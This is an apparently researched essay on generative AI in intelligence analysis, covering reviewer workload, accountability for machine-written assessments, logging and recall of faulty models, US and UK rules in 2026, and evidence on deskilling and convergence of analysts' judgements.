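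DASH 2 also shows that when a machine produces plans quickly, more of the work falls to the person who checks them. Suppose an officer needs two minutes to test whether each plan will work. Checking the machine's ten plans would take 20 minutes, longer than the staff took to write their own three. The officer may end up with a better plan, but will not have it sooner unless they stop checking.

### From an hour to a minute

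Suppose an intelligence agency produces eight assessments a day, and one reviewer spends an hour on each. The agency then buys software that drafts 480 a day. If the same reviewer has to approve them all in an eight-hour day, he or she has one minute for each.

In an hour, the reviewer can read the draft, open the cables behind it, and decide whether they agree. A minute is enough to read about 240 words, so the reviewer can't finish a one-page draft or check its sources. Under the agency's rules, the reviewer may still be the author of the judgement, but they have not formed one. The AI has gone from assisting analysts to replacing their judgement, without anyone deciding that it should. One manager made a reasonable choice to buy software that would save analysts some typing, and another reasonably accepted more requests because drafts had become quicker to produce.

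The agency would have slipped from level five almost to level six on the scale Parasuraman and colleagues used. At level five the machine needs a person's approval to act, and at level six it acts unless a person vetoes it.

Competition for readers makes it harder for agencies to resist cutting back on checks to save time. A commander sees at once that one agency's answer came a day after another's, but may not learn for years, if ever, which agency makes more errors.

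The agency could restore the hour of review for each draft by employing 60 reviewers, but that would use up much of the saving. It could also limit the number of drafts to what its one reviewer can read. Or it could accept that most drafts will go out unreviewed and choose which ones to review. The reviewer might spend half an hour on each of the 12 most important drafts and five minutes on each of 24 others picked at random, which fills the eight hours. The other 444 would go out labelled as machine-generated, as some of NGA's products already do. This would delegate those 444 reports to the machine, which may well be the right choice for counts of ships or lorries.

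To notice in time that reviewers have stopped forming the judgements they sign, an agency would have to record how long they spend on each draft and how often they open a source. Reviewers have stopped if they typically approve a draft in less time than it takes to read it.

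## Who answers for a judgement a machine has written?

Suppose a model writes that Syrian government forces are "unlikely" to use sarin in the next three months, a manager approves the report after reading it for a minute, and five weeks later there is an attack. The attack alone doesn't prove the report wrong, since an event with a 40 per cent chance counts as unlikely. But the minister who relied on the report will want somebody to answer for it. That can mean that somebody can explain how the agency reached the judgement, that somebody could have changed it before it went out, that somebody bears the consequences if the work was bad, or that the agency can find out whether it made an error, correct it and warn everyone who relied on it.

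People tend to use "accountable" for all four at once, though one can easily exist without another. An agency can sack a manager for a report that the manager had no real chance to improve. It can also correct an error that nobody can explain, as a software company does when it withdraws a faulty update.

| | Augmentation | Replacement | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can explain the judgement | The analyst who formed it | The approver can explain only the approval; the model's stated reasons may not be its real ones | An analyst, for items that reached one; for the rest, nobody |
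| Who could have changed it | The analyst, colleagues and editors | The approver, given time and access to the sources | For items the machine kept, only whoever set the sorting rule |
| Who bears the consequences | The analyst and the managers | The approver, or whoever chose the system | Often nobody, unless the agency names an owner for the rule |
| Whether the agency can find and correct errors | One product at a time, often from thin records | Across many products at once, if it kept logs | Only if somebody audits what the machine kept |

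Augmentation does best on the first three rows, provided that the analyst actually formed the judgement. Replacement has an advantage in the last row. After the sarin attack, investigators could remove one report from the model's material, run it again, and see whether its judgement changes from "unlikely" to "roughly even chance". They can't do that with an analyst, who now knows about the attack and can't forget the report. Delegation is weakest when nobody read the item, because the only human choice was a threshold that somebody set months earlier for thousands of items.

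### Citing a machine

In December 2024 ODNI issued a standard for citing public and commercial information, which covers AI-generated reporting, according to Federal News Network. *Sourcing for OSINT*, a Pangea Research guide for people who work with open sources, explains that analysts must treat an AI tool as a source and give enough detail for a reader to judge it. For a language model, the guide lists the version, the prompt and any standing instructions. For software that recognises objects in images, the list includes its training data, its accuracy and the confidence threshold the analyst chose.

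ODNI's own example is less demanding. *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, Mason's blog post for a company that sells open-source tools, reproduces it. The sample entry is supposed to describe what affects the source's credibility. It names an invented platform, TalkXYZ, and gives the prompt, which requests a formal report on Beijing with citations from National Geographic. But a reader can't judge from the prompt whether the answer is good.

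Calling a model a source is also a little misleading. If a model summarises three cables about a Syrian air base, the agency still has three sources, but an endnote for the summary makes it look like four. An analyst should cite the cables for the facts and the model for what it did with them, such as translating or summarising. If the model adds a claim that isn't in the cables, citing the model doesn't provide evidence for it. The standard is about public and commercial information, so it isn't clear that it covers a model working only on secret cables.

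### What "likely" is worth when a model writes it

A model might write "likely" only because reports of this kind often contain the word, and a sceptic could conclude that it means nothing.

A track record can give a model's "likely" a meaning, whatever happened inside the model. If 280 of 400 events that a model called likely took place, the rate is 70 per cent, which is within the American range of 55 to 80 per cent for that word. If only 200 did, the rate is 50 per cent, which is too low, however well the reports read. An agency can run this test more easily on a model than on an analyst, because a model can answer hundreds of archived questions in an afternoon. The agency would need to repeat the test for each new version and each subject, since a good record on elections is little evidence of accuracy on chemical weapons.

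Confidence is harder to assign because, under the American standards, it depends on the evidence and the reasoning. If an agency runs the sarin question 20 times, the model might answer "unlikely" 12 times, "roughly even chance" five times and "likely" three times. The agency can't treat that amount of agreement as the confidence level, since a model could give the same answer 20 times based on one forged cable.

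The answers differ because a language model usually picks each piece of its text partly at random. An agency can reduce the randomness, but a supplier's update or a change of hardware may still alter the result. It makes sense to check whether the same model, given the same documents and instructions, usually puts the likelihood in the same probability band. There is no point in requiring identical wording, which nobody demands of analysts. If the band often changes, the report shouldn't have used a single word for likelihood without a warning.

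Variation also gives people a way to cheat. If each run has a 15 per cent chance of producing "likely", an official who wants that word and tries ten times has an 80 per cent chance of getting it at least once. The version that goes out will look perfectly normal. A log therefore has to include the answers that nobody used:

| What the log holds | What an investigator can establish from it |
|---|---|
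| Model version, settings and standing instructions | Which other products might have the same fault |
| Every prompt and every answer, including discarded ones | Whether somebody repeated the question until the answer suited |
| The documents the model read, as they stood that day, and those a filter rejected | Whether it misread evidence or never received it |
| Each person's changes and approvals, with times | Who could have changed the judgement, and how long they had |
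| Later products that used the text | Who needs to hear about a correction |

MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that Pentagon software teams must already record the models, versions and significant datasets they use, and treat AI-written code as "unverified input". Developers remain fully accountable for the code, but they can test it before they release it, which an intelligence manager can't do with a forecast about sarin.

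### The rules in late 2026

The clearest American rule on human responsibility for AI-assisted analysis is ODNI's Intelligence Community Directive 505, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which Avril Haines, then director of national intelligence, signed on 17 January 2025. It says AI "must enable and enhance the decisions" of intelligence staff, who "shall remain responsible and accountable for the analysis, decisions, and outcomes" that draw on it. Staff must be able to challenge, reject or replace an AI system's recommendations. Readers must get a notice, such as a watermark, when AI produced or substantially influenced what they receive, unless secrecy or operational needs prevent it. Agencies must also audit their systems and enter each model in a central registry.

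These rules cover control, consequences and correction, at least on paper, but they don't require a person to form the judgement. A manager who approves a machine's report can be "responsible and accountable" for it without having done any of the analysis, so the directive doesn't rule out replacing analysts with AI.

Haines wrote the directive to carry out President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 of October 2024 and the framework issued with it. The framework didn't ban intelligence analysis based solely on AI output either, but it required a warning that would let readers recognise such analysis.

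Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance" on 5 June 2026. It does not require human judgement in analysis, and it mentions human oversight only in a complaint that America's competitors have too little regard for it. Under the heading "Accountability", commanders and agency heads "shall remain responsible and accountable" for meeting obligations on free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance, privacy and civil liberties. Accuracy comes under a different heading, where agencies must ensure that their systems are reliable and controllable, but no named person is answerable for a wrong assessment.

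One clause requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Its stated purpose is to protect the armed forces, but it would also help investigators. If agencies enforce it, they will at least know which model wrote a report.

It is hard to tell which of the older rules survive. The president appears to have cancelled the 2024 framework, since the words "associated guidance" presumably cover it, yet ODNI's *SI Ethics* page still listed it in November 2026, retitled as a framework for "SI". That stands for "super intelligence", which Trump has told the executive branch to use instead of "AI", according to MeriTalk's *Federal CISO*. The Trump administration had earlier amended Directive 505 to reflect its orders on diversity programmes, and left the rest in place. In April 2026 ODNI's *Intelligence Community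 Directives* still listed the directive, with a notice that policies were under review. Its status since June is unclear.

The memorandum also ordered a new policy for governing AI in national security systems within 90 days, by 3 September. A public version is hard to find, and a classified annex was due by the same date, so outsiders may not learn the full rules. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy campaign group EPIC accuses the memorandum of "lip service" to rights. Congress has set some limits on what a president can undo by memorandum. Under a statute summarised in PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3334m*, the director of national intelligence must have policies on auditing and testing AI and on tracking linked systems when a model changes. The director must still have these policies even if the wording on human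 responsibility is dropped.

In 2020 ODNI also published its *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community*, which commit the agencies to tempering the technology's suggestions with human judgement, especially where an action could deprive people of their civil liberties. A companion framework, quoted in Trajectory Magazine's *The Principles of AI*, calls for "human judgment and accountability at appropriate stages". That wording would allow an agency to have an analyst write the assessment, or to have a committee approve the software once a year. The principles are general norms, and ODNI says they do not modify or supersede law or policy, so they can't fill the gap the June memorandum left.

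Departments can also quietly change their own rules. The Department of Homeland Security, which has its own intelligence staff, revised its AI directive in September. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the directive now requires human oversight only for "high-impact" uses, whereas it previously also required it for significant or final decisions. The department's chief AI officer can waive any requirement, including a ban, as long as the exception is consistent with law and government-wide policy. Tom Bowman, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy & Technology, said, "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule" (FedScoop, *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*).

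Britain's Ministry of Defence, which includes the military intelligence staff, published *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* in 2022. Its principle on responsibility calls for "clearly defined means by which human control is exercised". The ministry must therefore define how a person exercises control, which goes further than naming who is responsible. The principle doesn't bind MI5, MI6 or GCHQ, which belong to other departments. For those agencies, the Data Protection Act 2018 restricts decisions made without human involvement that significantly affect an individual, with exceptions that include national security. But an assessment of whether a foreign government will use sarin isn't a decision about an individual in this sense. In both countries, the law gives clearer protection to the people a machine might judge than to the officials who might read its judgements.

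### Nineteen products

Agencies already have a procedure for correcting or withdrawing a faulty report. Under ODNI's *Intelligence Community Standards and Procedures for Revised or Recalled Intelligence Products* (2020), an agency issues a "substantive recall" when it has serious doubts about a product's accuracy, its source or its judgements. If the product is faulty but still valid overall, the agency issues a "substantive revision". Either way, it must tell everyone who received the original why it was recalled or revised and what they should do. Other agencies must then identify which of their own products repeat or rely on the faulty one and warn their readers.

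The CIA made the most public recent use of such corrections in February 2026. It withdrew 17 reports and revised two after the president's advisory board looked at about 300, according to a New York Times account relayed in Hoodline's *D.C. Spy Shake-Up as CIA Yanks 17 Biased Reports After Probe* (2026). The agency released redacted copies of three of the reports, on women in violent white extremist movements, pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa, and shortages of contraceptives during the pandemic.

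IANS's *CIA Retracts 19 Intel Reports for Bias, Failing "Analytic Standards"* quotes a senior official who objected that two reports relied on material from advocacy groups and that another commented on foreign political debates instead of threats of violence. The CIA didn't argue that events had proved the reports wrong. Anyone with the text can check the first objection against the tradecraft standards, but the second is about what the CIA ought to study, which is as much a policy question as a tradecraft one.

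The CIA's motive for retracting the reports is disputed. Tom Cotton, the Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the retractions and said he had been returning such reports for years because they contained no intelligence (CNN's *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards* (2026)). Mark Warner, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that intelligence professionals must make these judgements (Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products* (2026)). Lawfare's *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics* says the analysis appears sound and suggests that officials want to shape their own account of threats. The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem* says former officials who read the released reports also questioned the CIA's reasons, and warns that analysts will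 learn which conclusions are acceptable.

Outsiders can't settle this because 16 of the 19 reports are still secret. Political appointees can find real faults, but reviewers looking for one kind of bias will mostly find that kind. All three published reports concern gender or sexuality. A review of a random sample by career analysts, using criteria fixed in advance, would have been more convincing.

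Human authors can also be punished for a judgement that displeases someone. Lawfare recounts that in May 2025 the director of national intelligence fired two senior analysts over an assessment of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. Punishment encourages accuracy only if it is for bad work, because analysts who expect to be punished for unwelcome conclusions have a reason to write welcome ones.

The case also shows that agencies have to keep records for years. ODNI's citation standard requires analysts to keep, for at least one year, a record of fast-changing sources that shaped a conclusion, according to Pangea Research. The three published reports were between four and 11 years old when the CIA acted. An agency that kept its AI logs for only the one-year minimum would have none left to investigate.

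### Recalling a model

A faulty model could affect far more than 19 products. Suppose an agency discovers that one version, used in 4,000 products, counted reports that repeated one another as independent confirmation. The fault changed the judgement in 80 products, but nobody knows which. Rechecking all 4,000 at half an hour each would take 2,000 hours, about a year's work for one analyst. If the agency can tell from its logs that only 600 products drew on overlapping reports, rechecking those would take 300 hours.

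The agency could instead give the corrected model the same documents and see which judgements change. But if a tenth of judgements move to another band on any rerun, about 400 will change by chance, five times the number with a real fault. So the agency would have to run both versions of the model several times on each product and compare the averages.

The existing recall procedure is poorly suited to a fault in a model that has written many products. ODNI requires a separate notice for every product, and none of its five categories covers a product that may be wrong and is still being checked. A car maker that finds a faulty brake warns every owner at once and inspects the cars afterwards. An agency could likewise send one notice about the model version to everyone who had received its products, then recall individual reports as it found errors. The central registry of models would help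 only if the agency could connect each model to the products it wrote.

A single correction to a model can repair every future product, which no director could achieve with thousands of analysts. This also makes political interference easier. A director who dislikes a line of analysis by human authors has to retract reports or remove people, and senators and journalists can then argue about it. One sentence added to a model's standing instructions could shift every later report without any retraction or dismissal. The June memorandum forbids the use of AI to "embed ideological bias", but the argument over the 19 products shows how much people disagree about what counts as bias. The log should therefore record each change to the instructions and who ordered it, and an inspector outside the director's control should be able to read it.

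### The approver as a crumple zone

When a machine's report turns out to be badly wrong, the easiest person to blame is whoever approved it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how responsibility can fall on a person who had only limited control over an automated system. She compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the person takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

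One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel led operators to believe it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the blame still fell on the operators. A manager with one minute to approve a report on sarin is in a similar position, because the draft contains the model's conclusions but not the information it missed.

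Elish's idea of a crumple zone applies only where a person lacked the time, information or authority to do better. The log should show whether any of these was missing. The idea does not cover the commanders who reportedly bypassed alerts about old intelligence before the Minab strike, because they had real control over what happened next.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the technology policy scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people can't reliably perform the oversight these policies expect, and the evidence that reviewers miss many errors supports him. He also argues that the requirement does harm, because an agency can defend a flawed system by pointing to the person overseeing it, while the officials and companies responsible escape scrutiny. His criticism would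 apply to the right of American intelligence staff to "reject" an AI finding if nobody had tested whether they could recognise a bad one.

Green would put the burden on the institution. Before adopting a system, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan. Secret agencies can't easily open their plans to the public, but a congressional committee or an inspector general could review the evidence on the public's behalf. An agency whose reviewers caught only a fifth of planted errors would have to change the process or stop presenting review as a safeguard.

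The best reply to both critics is that people behave differently when they know they will have to answer for something. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, had students monitor a simulated flight with an automated aid that sometimes failed. The students made fewer errors of both omission and commission when they were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. A named approver may also refuse to sign, which an anonymous step in a process can't do. But the students could check the aid against accurate instruments, while an approver often has only the draft. Pressure on the reviewer also doesn't always work, since a bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference to the people who checked emissions figures. It can do harm if approvers protect themselves by softening every judgement.

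An agency can keep the benefit of a named approver without making one person take all the blame. The approver would sign to confirm specific things, such as having read the cables behind the main judgement, and could refuse without penalty if there wasn't time. The manager who set the number of reports per day would sign for that number, and the official who accepted the model would sign for its test results. If the sarin report turned out to be badly reasoned, and the log showed that the approver had only one minute to read it, the manager would have to answer for that time limit.

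## What happens to analysts' skill and to disagreement

An approver can vouch for a machine's report only if they can tell good analysis from bad, and today's approvers mostly learned to do that by writing reports themselves. Over several years, AI could change what analysts can do without it and how often they disagree with one another. Such disagreement is one of the ways an agency finds its mistakes.

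In June 2026 the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, published an article on both risks by a professor at the National Intelligence University. It argues that earlier technology gave analysts more material or delivered it faster, but left the reasoning to them. Generative AI suggests hypotheses, summarises evidence and builds arguments, which makes it a "co-author of analytic reasoning". It influences how analysts frame a problem at the start, and influences them again each time they consult it. The author expects junior analysts to have fewer of the exchanges with mentors that teach them to judge evidence, and analysts in general to drift towards the most common or mainstream interpretations.

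She makes five recommendations. Agencies should separate AI's contributions from people's and describe the prompts. They should insist on tradecraft that keeps people thinking, such as devil's advocacy and alternative analysis. They should use several models together with human judgement, so that analysts don't all reach the same answer. They should also teach analysts about AI's limitations and set up audits to examine when AI contributed to a mistake.

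The article reports no experiment, so its predictions are plausible but untested. The author holds that AI can't think, and mentions that a language model will, if asked, describe itself as unable to generate new knowledge, but a model's description of itself is poor evidence. Her predictions don't depend on whether AI can think, since a calculator can't think and people who use one still get less practice at arithmetic.

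None of the five recommendations has analysts practise without AI, although the article raises the loss of skill as an open question. Teaching analysts about AI may not protect them much. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a trial in which wrong advice from a model misled even physicians trained in AI literacy.

Loss of skill and loss of disagreement have different causes. An individual analyst can lose a skill, or never acquire it, because the machine does the work that would have provided practice. Analysts' views converge when many of them consult the same model, which could happen even if they all stayed skilled.

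### The person kept for the hard cases

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about industrial plants and aircraft, explains how automation erodes operators' skill. Designers automate the parts of a job they understand and leave the rest to the operator, including taking over when something goes wrong. Taking over requires more skill than routine operation, but operators develop that skill through routine operation, which the machine now does. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely step in.

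Delegation creates the same problem for analysts. In the earlier invented example, sending routine items to the machine cut the analyst's load from 1,000 items to 200, all of them unusual. The calculation assumed that the analyst would still get 10 per cent of those wrong. If the lack of routine practice raised that figure to 28 per cent, the analyst would do no better than the machine, and the gain from dividing the work would disappear.

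Bainbridge also noticed that the first automated plants depended on people who had learned to run them by hand, and that later operators wouldn't have that experience. Similarly, an analyst who joined an agency in 2010 wrote reports for more than a decade before language models could write usable ones. An agency could rely on such analysts to review AI output for years while its new analysts weren't developing the same skills. A pilot scheme staffed by experienced analysts wouldn't reveal the problem.

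Whether lost skill matters depends on what the agency still needs people for. It would matter little if AI did the whole job better and never needed help, but a lot if the agency counted on analysts to catch the AI's errors, take the unusual cases, or carry on when a supplier withdrew its model. Even an agency that replaced all its analysts would need someone who could judge how well the AI was doing their job.

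### Doctors before and after AI

No public study appears to have measured intelligence analysts' unaided skill before and after they began using AI. The closest evidence from working professionals concerns colonoscopy, where doctors look for growths in the bowel and software can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

In a 2025 Polish study, 19 doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the colonoscopies they did without it. The researchers compared two periods and didn't assign AI use at random, so something else may have changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, so the doctors may have found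 fewer adenomas because they were busier.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

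| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, neither group's unaided rate changed by more than chance could explain. This is reassuring, but the trial could have missed a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28 per cent to roughly 23, nearly as large as the Polish one. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase. That group's first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average, long enough for trainees to improve, so a flat result could hide slower learning.

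The timing of the tests may explain the different results. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they were tested without it, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the AI is gone. Most analysts would be like the Polish doctors, using AI nearly every day and working without it only occasionally, perhaps in an emergency. If the problem is a lapse of attention, a few weeks of unaided work might fix it.

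### Learning from an assistant that has the answer

New analysts may never acquire the skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Those with access to GPT-4 did 48 per cent better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam taken without AI. Other students, who used a version that gave hints but withheld solutions, did 127 per cent better in practice and showed no detectable loss in the exam.

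Experienced adults can also miss out on learning in this way. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar library of code. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution on request. All then took a quiz without AI. The half with the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the rest 67 per cent, according to a summary by Anthropic, which supported the research and sells such assistants. The AI users were not reliably faster at the tasks. The gap in quiz scores was widest on finding faults in code, which is the skill someone reviewing a machine's work needs most.

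Programmers who asked the assistant about concepts or for explanations, or who made sure they understood its code, averaged between 65 and 86 per cent, depending on their approach. Those who left writing or debugging the code to the assistant averaged between 24 and 39 per cent. But the programmers chose their own approach, so the difference may partly reflect keener programmers choosing to ask for explanations.

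AI may also make people try less hard. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a second experiment in which 585 adults worked on fraction problems. Some had an AI assistant for the first 11 problems, but nobody had one for the last three. The AI group solved 71 per cent of the last three, and the others solved 77 per cent. Within the AI group, people who had mostly asked for answers solved 65 per cent, those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, and those who had not used the AI solved 89 per cent.

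An earlier experiment by the same team produced a much bigger gap, 57 per cent against 74, but the comparison was uneven. The researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems. This removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only six of the 191 with it, because the AI could solve the problems for them. The second experiment fixed this by testing participants beforehand. Adults don't forget fractions in 15 minutes, so the remaining gap probably reflects effort more than lost skill. Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, whereas analysts have stronger reasons to keep trying.

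AI can also help people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study a topic such as gene editing and write an essay on it. Students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without it straight afterwards than the others, who averaged 56.3 per cent. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead. The gains lasted for students who used AI to explain the material and faded for those who had it write the essay, though only about 9 per cent of the AI users were clearly in the second group.

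A trial with patent lawyers is closer to an analyst's work, because it tested whether professionals could judge a technical document. Market Business News' *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* describes the three-month trial, run by the economist David Autor and six Google researchers, which 91 of 133 lawyers finished. Lawyers with an AI drafting tool wrote better drafts. When they later reviewed an application without it, those with at least seven years' experience did better than similar lawyers who had never had the tool. The newsletter The Signal puts their advantage at 0.45 standard deviations. Junior lawyers gained nothing on average, and their results varied more. Google paid for the trial and nearly a third of the lawyers dropped out, but the results suggest that people need some expertise before they can learn from a machine's draft.

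These experiments suggest that people learn with AI when they still do the thinking. Fan calls this a strong candidate explanation but says nobody has established it yet, because researchers have randomly assigned the kind of help people received but not how much of the thinking they did. Fan also warns that the evidence doesn't support a claim in either direction about the population as a whole.

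An agency may not notice when a junior analyst has stopped learning. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) had people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period with AI help. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone, and predictions based on their results with AI overestimated how well they would do alone. A manager who promotes junior analysts for their AI-assisted drafts could overestimate them in the same way, and might assign the review of a machine's work to someone who can't do it.

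Reversing the roles looks more promising. In another trial that Fan reviews, 968 people practised responding with empathy while AI assessed and guided them, and they improved by nearly one standard deviation. A junior analyst could write the draft and have AI criticise it, as in REASON. But a mentor has often met the officials who will read the report, and knows which of last year's judgements went wrong and why. None of these experiments tested AI as a substitute for a mentor with that knowledge.

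### Three analysts and one model

Suppose that three analysts each answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the Syrian government ordered an attack, and each is wrong 20 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two of them are wrong is

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

The majority is therefore wrong in 10.4 per cent of cases, about half as often as any one analyst. If all three take their answer from the same model and it is wrong 20 per cent of the time, they are wrong together and the majority does no better than one person. The middle row of the table assumes that half of each analyst's errors come from a source they share:

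| The analysts' errors | Majority is wrong | All three agree | Wrong when all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10.4% | 52% | 1.5% |
| Half from a shared source | 13.1% | 73% | 13.8% |
| All from a shared source | 20% | 100% | 20% |

The greater danger is a unanimous wrong answer, shown in the last column. When half of the errors are shared, the majority is wrong only slightly more often than if the analysts were independent, but a unanimous answer is wrong nine times as often. A minister who hears three analysts agree will probably treat that as strong evidence, and nothing in the reports would show that it had become weak.

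Consulting the same model can still be worthwhile if the model is accurate enough. If it is wrong only 8 per cent of the time and all three analysts follow it, their error rate is also 8 per cent, compared with 10.4 per cent for a majority vote of independent analysts. But the agency can no longer use disagreement between analysts to spot the remaining errors, and a foreign service that deceives the model will mislead all three. Analysts were never fully independent, because they read the same cables, and Curveball's inventions misled many of them at once.

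Evidence on whether AI makes people's work more alike is mixed. In *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had nearly 300 people write short stories, some with ideas from a language model. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas more creative, but those stories were more similar to one another. Contractor and Reyes found no such effect in their students' essays, even though a detector flagged much more of the AI group's text as machine-written.

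The tasks may explain the difference. The story writers could have written about almost anything, so an idea from the model replaced one of their own. The students had a set question and the same introductory reading, so their essays would probably have been similar even without AI. If so, analysts risk less by using AI to word an answer to a set question than by using it to supply the hypotheses. But both studies measured how similar the texts were, and two similar reports can reach opposite conclusions. It matters more to an agency whether its analysts make the same mistakes.

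### AI as the dissenter

AI could also produce more disagreement than most offices have now. The Cipher Brief argues that AI makes the analysis of competing hypotheses more important and more achievable. In this method, the analyst lists every plausible explanation, checks each piece of evidence against all of them, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. A witness report of a gas cloud over Khan Shaykhun, for example, would fit both governments' explanations, so it wouldn't help the analyst choose between them.

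The method is slow by hand, but a language model can draft the whole comparison in minutes. It can also make the best case for the explanation the analyst rejected, or look for an explanation the draft left out. Analysts who dissent may worry about their careers, especially after the dismissal of two senior analysts over the Tren de Aragua assessment. A language model doesn't face that risk, but whoever controls its instructions could tell it to be more agreeable.

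An objection that a model produces on request is easier to dismiss than one from a colleague, because the model would have argued the other side just as readily. When an analyst who usually goes along with the office refuses to sign a report, the refusal is some evidence that the report is flawed. Analysts may also start to skim a model's objections if it raises ten to every draft. And if every office uses the same model to find neglected hypotheses, they may all miss the same ones. Using several models would help only to the extent that they miss different things.

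Supporters also expect AI to give analysts more time to think, which was Licklider's hope for computers in 1960. Whether it does depends on managers, who could just as easily ask for more reports.

Analysts who consult the same model first may all anchor on its answer. If three analysts write down their own conclusions separately and then have the model critique each one, the agency keeps three independent views and gets a critique of each. The analysts also get practice, because they have to do enough of the work alone to reach a conclusion worth critiquing.

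### A trial with new analysts

An agency could test whether AI erodes skill by randomly assigning its new analysts to three groups for a year. One group would work without AI, another would write drafts for AI to criticise, and the third would edit drafts written by AI. Every three months, all the analysts would work without AI to judge archived cases with known outcomes. If the editors fell behind, this would support the fear that analysts who start out editing AI drafts never develop skill. If the group that received AI criticism did better than the group without AI, this would support using AI as a critic and tutor.

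The agency would need about 30 people in each group to have a four in five chance of detecting a gap as large as the one among Shen and Tamkin's programmers. To detect a gap of 0.4 standard deviations, which could still matter over a career, it would need about 100 in each group. That is probably too many for one office, but several agencies could run the trial together. A year would also be too short to show the effects of a decade spent editing.

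Convergence would be quicker to test. The agency could give 60 analysts the same 50 archived questions and let a random half consult the same AI model. If each analyst was wrong 20 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, any two would both be wrong on about 4 per cent of the questions. Hard questions raise that figure even without AI, so the agency would have to compare the two halves rather than measure either against 4 per cent. If pairs who used the model were both wrong on 9 per cent of the questions and pairs who didn't on 6 per cent, the model would be making analysts more likely to be wrong on the same questions, unless it had also raised their individual error rates.
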